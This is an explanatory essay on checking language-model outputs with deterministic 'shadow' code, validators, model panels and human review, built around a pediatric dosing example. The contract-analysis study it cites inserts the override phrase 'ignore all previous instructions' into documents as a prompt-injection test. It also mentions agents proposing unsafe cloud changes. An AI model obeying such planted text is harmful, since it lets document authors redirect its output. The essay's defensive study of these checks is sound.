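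Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. For every input, they compared each program's 241 output values with those from another program that had already gone through several million tests.

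Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 127 inputs would have caused two or more to fail.

Some of the shared faults were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and the shared failures included programs from both universities.

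Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous process, that the testing was inadequate and that the programs were too small. They also said that their own later experiment had found very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. They found no test of independence in the published accounts of the UCLA experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for independence, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. According to the reply, that experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy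 as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

Voting among extra versions still helped a great deal, but far less than the usual calculation, which assumes independent failures, would have predicted. The reply reports that single programs failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one.

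Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that voting gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true when the system must keep running, but the pharmacy can fall back on a pharmacist, so Joseph's criticism matters more there than it did for the missile system. If the model and the parser return different wrong doses, the disagreement stops the order. A wrong dose gets through only if both return the same one.

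The experiment covered one small problem and used student programmers, so its numbers don't predict how often a language model and a parser will fail together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce and that people have started experimenting with them. Versions from one model might share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because the students had different educations.

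### A check that may be perfect

Engineers can't safely multiply two failure rates, but *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies two other numbers that engineers can multiply. The work grew out of a safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its target was to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

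Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps.

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the two can't fail together.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
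3. Both therefore fail, at most, when A fails and B is imperfect. B either has a flaw or doesn't, whichever demand arrives, so once p_A and p_B are known, their product is the probability of this combination.

Suppose the pharmacy's model writes an order over the limit for 1% of prescriptions, and the engineers estimate a 1% chance that the limit rule has any flaw. The bound is 1 in 10,000, as in the first calculation, but its meaning is different. There is a 99% chance that no order over the limit ever gets through, and a 1% chance that such orders get through for up to 1 in 100 prescriptions.

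This bound is useful only if the check has a real chance of being perfect. Littlewood and Rushby list evidence that could support such a claim, including a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it and tests without failures. The pharmacy can collect all of that for a rule with one multiplication and one comparison, but not for the parser, which has already misread prescriptions that increase a dose. So p_B is 1, and the bound is just the model's error rate. The same applies to a second language model, or to any other program too complex to be free of faults. Such checks can still catch many errors, as the extra versions did in the voting experiment, but that doesn't lower the bound.

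The bound counts only violations of the property that matters, so any doubt about whether the written rule is right has to raise p_B. It also assumes that the system contains little besides the two components. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data. That software had no separately designed backup, and they conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

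Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one often go with doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor thinks the engineers were equally likely to have been careful, making both numbers 0.2%, or careless, making both 1.8%. Each number averages 1%, and the product of those averages is 1 in 10,000. But multiplying the two numbers in each case and then averaging the results gives 1.64 in 10,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss this problem of linked beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

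### Causes that the model and the check share

A common-cause failure is one fault or misunderstanding that makes both the model and the check wrong on the same input. A mistaken specification can cause one. Suppose the correct limit for a drug is 30 mg per kilogram per day, but someone types 40 into the table that supplies both the validator and the model's instructions. The model might then approve 750 mg a day for the 20 kg child, whose limit should be 600 mg, and the validator would approve it too. A proof that the validator correctly implements the written rule would still succeed, because it doesn't check the rule against the medical evidence.

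Writing the rule twice helps only if the two versions have different origins. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one author wrote specifications in three languages, and they call the independence of those specifications "syntactic only". The pharmacy should have a second person take the limit from the original guideline without looking at the table.

A faulty source record also makes the model and the check fail together. If the record gives a child's weight as 30 kg instead of 20 kg, a model calculating the dose and a validator calculating the dose limit will both use 30 kg. Without relying on the model, the pharmacy could compare the recorded weight with the one from the last visit and with the usual range for the child's age.

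The fault can also come earlier, when scanning software converts the prescription to text. If the software reads "250" on a fax as "200", the model and the parser both receive 200, and their outputs match. To catch such errors, the pharmacy would have to give the parser a separate reading of the fax, or have a person compare some transcriptions with the originals.

A check may also depend on fields the model extracted. The pharmacy's code avoids this for the weight by copying it from the record, but the validator also needs the drug's name to select the right limit. If it takes the name from the model's order, and the model has confused hydroxyzine with hydralazine, the validator will test the dose against the wrong drug's limit. The parser can supply the name instead, and the gate can hold the order if that name differs from the model's.

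Translation into logic is harder to make independent. Some systems have a language model turn a written rule or request into a formula, which a solver then tests. Suppose a hospital's policy is that children under 12 may have a drug only if a specialist approves. The model might write the condition as

age ≥ 12 or specialist_consulted

A child's order would satisfy this formula even if the specialist was consulted and said no. The solver would correctly report that the order meets the condition, because it receives only the formula and not the original sentence. If the model translated the policy again for each order, it might write "approved" on one run and "consulted" on the next, so the whole check would not be deterministic even though the solver is. In the J.P. Morgan study of plans, incomplete translations by GPT-5 likewise let some bad plans through a model checker.

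The pharmacy can have the model translate the policy sentence into a formula once, have a person compare the two, and then store the formula as a fixed rule. This makes the check deterministic, but any mistake the reviewer misses will affect every order the rule applies to.

### When a model writes the rules

The French company CLEARSY is trying this approach on railway data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the company checks data for the European Train Control System (ETCS), such as speed limits and the positions of balises, the track beacons that send information to trains. Errors in this data could let a train run too fast. The language model Claude wrote the rules in B, a mathematical notation based on logic and set theory, as well as the parsers that prepare the data. A solver tests the data against the rules, and people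 review what Claude wrote.

One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart, but it covers only pairs on the same section of track. The engineers still have to write the rules for balises on different sections, so the solver can pass two balises that are too close together on either side of a section boundary.

Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules in the ETCS specifications and found that 43 could be tested with the data they had. So far, the project has formalized 22 of the 43, plus 60 engineering rules from other sources. In a trial of 42 rules on a data set with planted errors, 28 rules had no violations and 7 had violations, each matching a planted error. The other 7 had nothing to test, for example because the data contained no item of the relevant type. The solver reports these separately, so nobody can mistake them for passed tests.

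Claude also made plausible mistakes. It sometimes confused positions measured along one section of track with positions measured across the network, and some of its distance rules covered more than the specification required. The ETCS simulator rejected one scenario Claude wrote, although its syntax was valid. Checks like these catch some errors, but a rule that runs can still differ from the specification. Reviewers therefore compare each rule with its source and reject it if it is too broad or too narrow.

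Claude wrote both the rules and the parsers, so one misunderstanding could affect both. For instance, if both measured a balise's position from the wrong end of the track, the results might look consistent. Human review is the main defence against this, but Lecomte and Germain have not yet published its results. Apart from the planted errors, they report results for only three rules on one small database, and the solver found no violations there.

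*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, April 2026) shows why a rule's agreement with past data isn't enough. The study started with a rule that predicted when a self-driving car would stay in its lane. The rule was wrong about 27 of 198 simulated runs. Eight versions of language models each revised it, and all eight revised rules matched all 198 runs.

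Some of the revisions had no justification beyond those runs. In one example, a model changed the condition 0 < ARG1 to 0 < ARG1 < 8, although nothing in the description of the car's intended operating conditions supported the upper limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the experts rated the share of valid conditions at only 0.2 but gave its explanation the full score of 1.0. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 1.0 for validity and 0.5 for its explanation. A reviewer who judged the rules by their explanations could therefore have chosen the worse rules.

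The study is preliminary and covers one driving system. It also scored the revised rules on the same 198 runs it had supplied for revising them, so the perfect match is weak evidence of how they would perform in new situations.

Whether a tighter condition is safer depends on whether the rule lets orders through or stops them. If the pharmacy queues orders only for doses between 0 and 500 mg, lowering the upper limit to 300 mg will stop some correct orders. But if a rule stops orders above 800 mg a day, adding "and the child is under 10" will let some overdoses through. Either edited rule could still give the right result on all of last month's orders if none of them fell in the range affected by the edit.

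### Panels of language models

Another way to look for independence is to ask several language models. Suppose two validators each miss a fraction p of bad orders, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same orders. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose two validators each miss 5% of bad orders, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss 0.25% of bad orders if ρ is 0, about 2.6% if ρ is 0.5, and 5% if ρ is 1, in which case the second validator catches no bad orders that the first misses.

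In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) built a panel of models around this idea to review changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. An agent might propose deleting old files without noticing that they are the only usable backup. The panel has two, four or seven models, depending on the change's risk. The system chooses models from different families and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. It weights their votes by past reliability, and some roles can veto a change. Ordinary code then verifies the votes before the change can run.

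They tested the panel on invented changes to cloud systems.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel using one model throughout did no better than the single model, which fits the idea that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. But the comparison isn't exact, because that panel used a small, fast model. The fixed rules were also at a disadvantage because they checked only the structured request, not the evidence behind it. A rule that could check whether a backup was the last one might have caught some of the changes the fixed rules missed.

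The 0.3% figure comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times, so it amounts to about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The researchers generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them using their own rules, and real changes may be less predictable.

He and Yu also simulated increasing correlation between the panel members' failures. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. He and Yu don't guarantee that approved changes are safe, and they advise measuring the correlations again when the models, prompts or types of task change. Their system treats validators from the same model family as highly correlated unless data show otherwise, which would be a sensible default for the pharmacy too.

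A panel could help the pharmacy with prescriptions that the parser can't read. But if the child's record has the wrong weight, every model on the panel will read the same wrong number, whichever company made it.

### Testing for shared failures

The pharmacy can start by listing everything the check reads and tracing each item to its source. Any item that the model wrote or also reads could cause the model and the check to fail together.

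A pharmacist can audit a random sample of prescriptions to measure how often the model and the parser both fail. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 prescriptions and the parser on 200. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 prescriptions. If the pharmacist finds 30, the two are clearly failing together. If they give the same wrong answer in 12 of those 30 cases, comparing their outputs will miss those 12 errors.

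Engineers should plant errors at several points in a test copy of the system. These seeded errors can reveal a cause of failure shared by the model and the check before it leads to a real mistake.

| Where to plant the error | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's finished order | Change 250 mg to 200 mg | Whether the check catches this kind of error |
| The transcribed prescription | Change "250" to "200" before either component reads it | Whether anything compares the text with the original |
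| The child's record | Change 20 kg to 30 kg | Whether anything tests the weight |
| The table of limits | Change 30 mg/kg to 40 mg/kg | Whether anyone compares the table with the guideline |
| A translated rule | Change "approved" to "consulted" | Whether reviewers or test cases catch a bad translation |

A check can catch nearly all the errors planted to test it and still miss many of the model's own. Popov and Strigini discuss how hard it is to choose planted faults that represent real ones. Suppose engineers change 500 doses at random and the check misses five, or 1%. If it also misses 30 of 100 errors that the model made, 30% is the better estimate for the joint-failure formula. Planted errors are still useful for confirming that the check works and for testing dangerous cases that the model hasn't yet produced.

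Audits become impractical when the claimed rate of shared errors is very low. To show with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 prescriptions end in a shared error, the pharmacy would need to audit about 30,000 prescriptions and find no such error. At a minute each, that would take a pharmacist 500 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in a billion would require about three billion prescriptions. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability levels.

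## When is a deterministic shadow justified?

A shadow takes work to write and maintain, and it stops some correct orders. It is worth having only if the answer to all of these questions is yes.

1. Would a wrong output cause serious or irreversible harm?
2. Can someone write down the property that a right output must have?
3. Can code check or compute that property reliably, using inputs the model can't alter?
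4. Is there time to check the output and act on the result?
5. Is there a safe fallback?
6. Does the check make different errors from the model?

The questions apply to validators too. Asking them in this order saves effort, because a team can usually answer the first in one meeting but needs to audit many real orders to answer the last.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives an example of a rule that only partly passes the second test. A firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a team leaves that decision to code, the code may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will certify something nobody assessed. If the team has a language model compare the dates, it only wastes a model call.

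A person should decide which conditions code can settle, because models do this inconsistently. Rhodes had four models classify 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance for US brokers. GPT-4o classified 41 as suitable for code, while Llama-3.1-70B classified 145 as suitable. But on 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o classified more as suitable than Llama did, 62 compared with 48. Those models are old, but a newer reasoning model was even more likely to assign judgements to code. Language models supplied most of the reference labels, so the study's error rates are rough, but the disagreement between models doesn't depend on those labels.

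The third test can fail even when a rule looks simple. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it from setting the `customer_consent_logged` field to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can easily read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only show what the agent claimed.

The code itself is usually fast enough. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on an agent's actions, took about 3 microseconds per decision. Using a language model for the same job took 347 calls over 250 simulated airline tasks, and how well the agent completed the tasks did not differ significantly between the two methods. The fallback also needs time. A chat reply that appears word by word fails the fourth test unless the system holds the text back until the check finishes.

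### Dose limits, shift reports and tone

The table applies the tests to the pharmacy's dose limit, the facts in an industrial shift report, and the tone of written advice for parents.

| Test | Daily dose limit | Facts in a shift report | Tone of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes | Sometimes, as when the next crew isn't told of a fault | Sometimes |
| Written property | Yes, a maximum per kilogram | Yes for times and severity levels, no for whether a fault is still active | No |
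| Reliable code and trusted inputs | Yes, if the weight is right | Yes for fields that code can copy | No, only for signs such as banned words |
| Time to act | Yes | Yes, before the next shift | Yes, if the message can wait |
| Safe fallback | A pharmacist | The original log | A nurse writes the advice |
| Different errors | Mostly, but both depend on the record | Yes for copied fields | Nothing reliable to compare |

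The deterministic dose limit is justified, and its potential benefit is large. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Systems on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Clinics* estimates that record systems with recommended functions for children, including dose-range checks, could have prevented over 83% of the prescribing errors it found, though this figure is a judgement about past errors rather than a measured effect.

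Whether a dose passes the check depends on the child's weight. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a hospital system that warns staff if a weight is below the 3rd or above the 97th percentile, or differs from the previous one by about 10%. The code also has to add up the right doses. *OntoPharma*, a program that checks prescriptions, adds doses of the same ingredient taken by different routes, but it leaves out medicines prescribed "as needed", which could put a child over the daily limit.

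The limit may also be uncertain. *Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients* found that high doses caused 30.3% of the alerts for children in Swedish pharmacies, and suggests that one reason is the weak evidence behind many dosing recommendations. For infusion pumps in a neonatal intensive care unit, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* set preliminary limits at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. The researchers let staff override any limit, because intensive care sometimes requires more than the usual maximum. The pharmacy's gate allows for this by letting a pharmacist release an order.

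The shift report passes in part. Microsoft's engineers took only hours to sort the fields of their summary into those that code could copy and those that needed interpretation. Judging whether a fault was still active at the end of the shift requires reading the whole timeline, so the model still fills in that field, and a person should check it if an error could hurt someone. The engineers sorted the fields by their definitions and did not confirm the split with the people who use the reports.

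Tone fails the second test. Code could count long sentences or block words such as "dangerous", but it would then stop a useful warning such as "this rash can be dangerous, so call us tonight" and let through a cold message that frightens a parent. A person or a trained model should assess the tone. Code can still check that the message includes the clinic's emergency number, because that question has a definite answer.

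### If code can compute the answer, why keep the model?

The shadow seems pointless whether or not the parser is reliable. If the parser is reliable, the pharmacy could put its answers in the queue and remove the model. If it is unreliable, its disagreements with the model are mostly noise.

This objection is correct when code can handle every input and every field. If doctors entered the drug, dose and frequency in separate boxes, the pharmacy would have no text for a model to interpret, so it should remove the model and keep the limit rule.

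The pharmacy's parser can read only about 1,600 of 2,000 prescriptions a day, so the model or a pharmacist still has to read the other 400, but that doesn't justify running both the parser and the model on the 1,600. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* suggests using a rule-based program first and a language model only when the program can't extract the dose with confidence, possibly with a person reviewing the model's answers.

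For the 1,600 prescriptions, the model is in effect a check on the parser, and the earlier invented figures show what that check adds. After the pharmacy fixed the parser's error on dose increases, the two still disagreed on 32 of every 1,000 prescriptions. The model was wrong in 27, the parser was wrong in two, and three prescriptions were ambiguous. The parser alone would therefore queue about three wrong orders and five doubtful ones a day, plus any errors that the model shares. Adding the model stops those eight orders, but it also sends pharmacists about 43 prescriptions a day that the parser read correctly.

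At three minutes each, the 43 unnecessary reviews take about two hours a day. The pharmacy might accept that extra work to stop eight wrong or doubtful doses for children. If better rules reduced the parser's errors to one a month, the pharmacy should stop using the model on prescriptions the parser can read.

Running both can also make sense during a replacement. If the pharmacy already had a rule-based reader and wanted to replace it with a model, the old reader could serve as the shadow while the team collected evidence. The team should set an end date, or it may end up maintaining both indefinitely.

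Some tasks need a language model only to write the rules. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model writes rules for assessing company founders as Python functions, which then run without it, so assessing 100,000 founders takes no more model calls than assessing 1,000. People can also inspect and correct the functions, but the rules still need the kind of review that CLEARSY's engineers give theirs.

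### A cost example

Suppose a smaller pharmacy handles 100,000 orders a year, and its model gets 1% of them wrong. A shadow would stop 60% of the wrong orders and flag 2% of the right ones. Each alarm costs $20 of a pharmacist's time, each run costs $0.01, and upkeep costs $150,000 a year. All these figures are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders stopped | 100,000 × 1% × 60% | 600 |
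| Right orders flagged | 99,000 × 2% | 1,980 |
| Cost of alarms | 2,580 × $20 | $51,600 |
| Cost of runs | 100,000 × $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Upkeep | | $150,000 |
| Total cost | | $202,600 |

Dividing $202,600 by 600 gives about $338. The shadow pays for itself if a wrong order that reaches a patient costs more than that on average. The calculation assumes that pharmacists correct every wrong order they are shown and that delaying a right order does no harm.

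Upkeep makes up about three quarters of the cost, and writing rules may be only a small part of that upkeep. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) estimates that an experienced annotator needs 5 to 8 minutes to write a rule from a policy document, or about 6 to 10 hours for the 77 rules it took from a US health privacy regulation. The pharmacy also has to pay people to update drug lists, test changes and find out why the parser misread a prescription.

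The break-even cost depends on the circumstances.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a released error |
|---|---|
| None | $338 |
| Twice as many orders | $213 |
| The limit rule already stops 200 of the 600 wrong orders | $497 |
| The model is wrong on 0.1% of orders instead of 1% | $3,203 |

If the pharmacy already has a limit rule, it should count only the errors that the shadow stops and the rule would miss. The last row shows that a better model can make the same shadow poor value, because the shadow stops only 60 errors while upkeep and false alarms cost almost as much as before.

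An average cost is a poor guide when a few errors can kill. If one in 10,000 wrong orders would cause a death, stopping 600 wrong orders a year would prevent 0.06 deaths, at about $3.4 million per death prevented. At a rate of one in 1,000, the cost would be about $340,000, and at one in 100,000, about $34 million. The pharmacy is unlikely to have enough data to distinguish these rates, so a precise break-even figure would give false confidence.

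The hospital pays for the shadow, but the child bears most of the harm from an error, so a calculation that included only the hospital's own losses would undervalue the check. If a law, a regulator or a contract requires a safeguard, the hospital has to provide one even if it costs more than it saves. The calculation can still help the hospital choose the cheapest design that meets the requirement.

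### Validators, explanations and human review

A validator alone is often the alternative that takes the least work. The limit rule stops overdoses without reading the prescription, so the pharmacy has no parser to maintain. A validator is enough when every harmful error breaks a rule that someone can write. The limit rule doesn't stop underdoses such as the 200 mg order, so if those matter, the pharmacy also needs the shadow or a person to compare the order with the prescription.

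In another design, code makes every decision and the model only explains the results. *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026, ICCS) tested this on contracts. Code searches each contract with 25 pattern-matching rules and lists the clauses that match, such as unlimited liability clauses. The model receives the list, but not the contract, and writes an explanation that can't change the findings.

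The code's findings for each document never varied in 300 runs on 15 documents. A language model given the whole task produced an average of 18.3 different sets of output per document in 20 runs. Guntupalli inserted instructions such as "ignore all previous instructions" into documents, and the code's original findings stayed the same in all 16 tests.

The rules produce the same findings on every run by design, but this doesn't show that the findings are right. On 85 synthetic documents, the rules raised 14 false alarms and missed five clauses. In two employment contracts, they missed a clause on lawyers' fees because no rule covered its wording, and they would miss it on every run. Guntupalli gives no comparable error counts for the language model, so the study can't show which method was more accurate. The study also measured how much the explanations varied but not whether they were correct,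 and a fluent explanation could make a wrong finding more convincing.

This design suits the 1,600 prescriptions the parser can read, if the parser is accurate enough to decide alone. The model could then explain to a doctor why the limit rule blocked an order. The design doesn't help with the other 400 prescriptions, because the code makes no decision about them for the model to explain.

Human review covers more than either kind of code, because a pharmacist can notice that a drug makes no sense for the child's illness. Reviewing all 100,000 orders in the cost example at $20 each would cost $2 million a year, about ten times as much as the shadow. People also miss errors, especially when most of what they read is correct.

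*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, in which a physician and a language model together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. This supports human review with a model's help, but the study did not include a deterministic check in the comparison.

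### Asking for help at a calibrated threshold

If nobody can write the rule, the system can still ask a person when the model is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. If a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, no validator can determine which one the user meant.

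The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities may not match how often the model is right, so KnowNo sets its threshold from examples with known answers.

1. Collect N examples. For each one, subtract the probability the model gave the right action from 1, so that a high score means the model did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
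3. For a new instruction, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. The method guarantees that the remaining actions include the right one at least 85% of the time, averaged over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold slightly so that the guarantee holds for their particular set with 99% confidence.

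In a kitchen test with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler threshold method needed help in 81% of trials to match that success rate. Without help, the robot chose the right plan in 62% of trials. The models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on a good model, because a weaker one leads to more requests for help.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the examples, people give correct answers, and the model's input describes the relevant objects. A pharmacy that started serving a new clinic would have to collect new examples. Trivial and fatal errors also count equally toward the failure rate. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10,000 by this method, the pharmacy would need at least 9,999 labelled prescriptions, because with fewer, the position in step 2 would be past the end of the list.

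KnowNo could help with smudged prescriptions that the parser can't read. The limit rule should still check the resulting orders.

### How often to check

Once the shadow exists, each run costs a cent, so the pharmacy should run it on every order. Deciding how often to check matters for expensive checks, such as a long simulation or a second reading by a pharmacist.

Samani and Atkeson recommend a method from decision theory called value of information. A system should check an output when acting on it directly has a higher expected cost than checking it first, including the cost of the check's own errors. As a formula, a check is worthwhile if

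p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

where p is the probability that the order is wrong, d is the share of wrong orders the check catches, and L is the loss from a released error. On the other side, c is the cost of the check, f is the share of right orders it stops, and r is the cost of stopping one.

Suppose a pharmacist's reading costs $20, catches 90% of wrong orders and stops 2% of right ones, at a cost of $50 each. A released error costs $1,000. The reading is then worthwhile if p is above about 2.3%. If the model is wrong on 4% of the prescriptions the parser can't read, a pharmacist should read all of those. If it is wrong on 1% of the others, a reading would prevent an expected loss of $9 at a cost of about $21. (The $1,000 is only for illustration, and a higher figure for harm to a child would justify many more readings.)

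*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method. A first check, which uses few resources, scores each answer. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a second, more resource-intensive check. It uses the second check's verdicts to adjust both thresholds. The method solved 43.1% of Sudoku puzzles with 2.87 second checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 when the second check examined every move. The first check alone solved 33.6%.

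How many thorough checks the method avoids depends on how clearly the quick check separates right answers from wrong ones. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive, the method solved 60% with two thorough checks per problem, while thoroughly checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. The method's error guarantee is an average over all decisions, so errors could be concentrated in one type of problem, or one drug.

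Both methods need some random checks even when the model seems reliable. Samani and Atkeson explain that a system learns only about the outputs it uses or checks. A system that stopped checking GPT-4's Blocksworld plans because most had been valid would not detect a later decline in their quality. In the pharmacy, an update could introduce errors that the parser and the limit rule both miss. If pharmacists read only the prescriptions the parser couldn't read, their records of the model's errors would look unchanged.

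The pharmacy can have pharmacists read all 400 unreadable prescriptions a day and a random 1% of the other 1,600. Over 30 days, they would read 12,000 unreadable prescriptions and 480 others. Suppose they find 480 errors in the first group and three in the second. Dividing the 483 errors by the 12,480 prescriptions read gives 3.9%, which is too high because hard prescriptions are over-represented. Each error in the random sample represents 100 prescriptions, so a better estimate is (480 + 300) / 60,000, or 1.3%. If an update raised the error rate on the easier prescriptions to 5%, the monthly sample would contain about 24 errors instead of three.

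Samani and Atkeson also recommend giving older results less weight when estimating reliability if the model might change without notice. They distinguish these estimates from an independently verified mechanism, which can stay in place however much the system relies on the model. The pharmacy can therefore vary how many orders pharmacists read, but it should never treat the model's good performance as a reason to switch off the limit rule.

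### When to retire a shadow

The pharmacy should retire the shadow if doctors start entering orders in structured fields, since the model and the parser would have no text to read. It should also consider retiring it if the model improves so much that the shadow stops few errors, or if another check stops the same errors. If nobody can keep the parser and its tables up to date, the shadow will raise more false alarms and may start to let wrong orders through.

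The number of alarms can fall even if the model hasn't improved, because the parser may be making the same new errors as the model or returning "no answer" more often. The random sample of orders can help show why the number fell.

Before retiring the shadow, the team should use the log to count the past year's errors that the shadow stopped and every other check accepted. This puts no patient at risk, whereas switching the shadow to observing mode would release some wrong orders. If the count is 600, the cost example suggests keeping the shadow. If it is six, the break-even cost would be over $30,000 per error, and the pharmacy might do better to spend the money on more pharmacist time. The team should also look at the errors themselves, because six tenfold overdoses would be a reason to keep the shadow for the drugs involved.

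Before retiring the shadow, the pharmacy should confirm that no legal duty or safety case depends on it. The pharmacy can then retire it one field or group of drugs at a time, starting where an error would do the least harm. Afterwards, pharmacists should keep reading the random sample, and the team should keep a working copy of the parser for at least one more model update.
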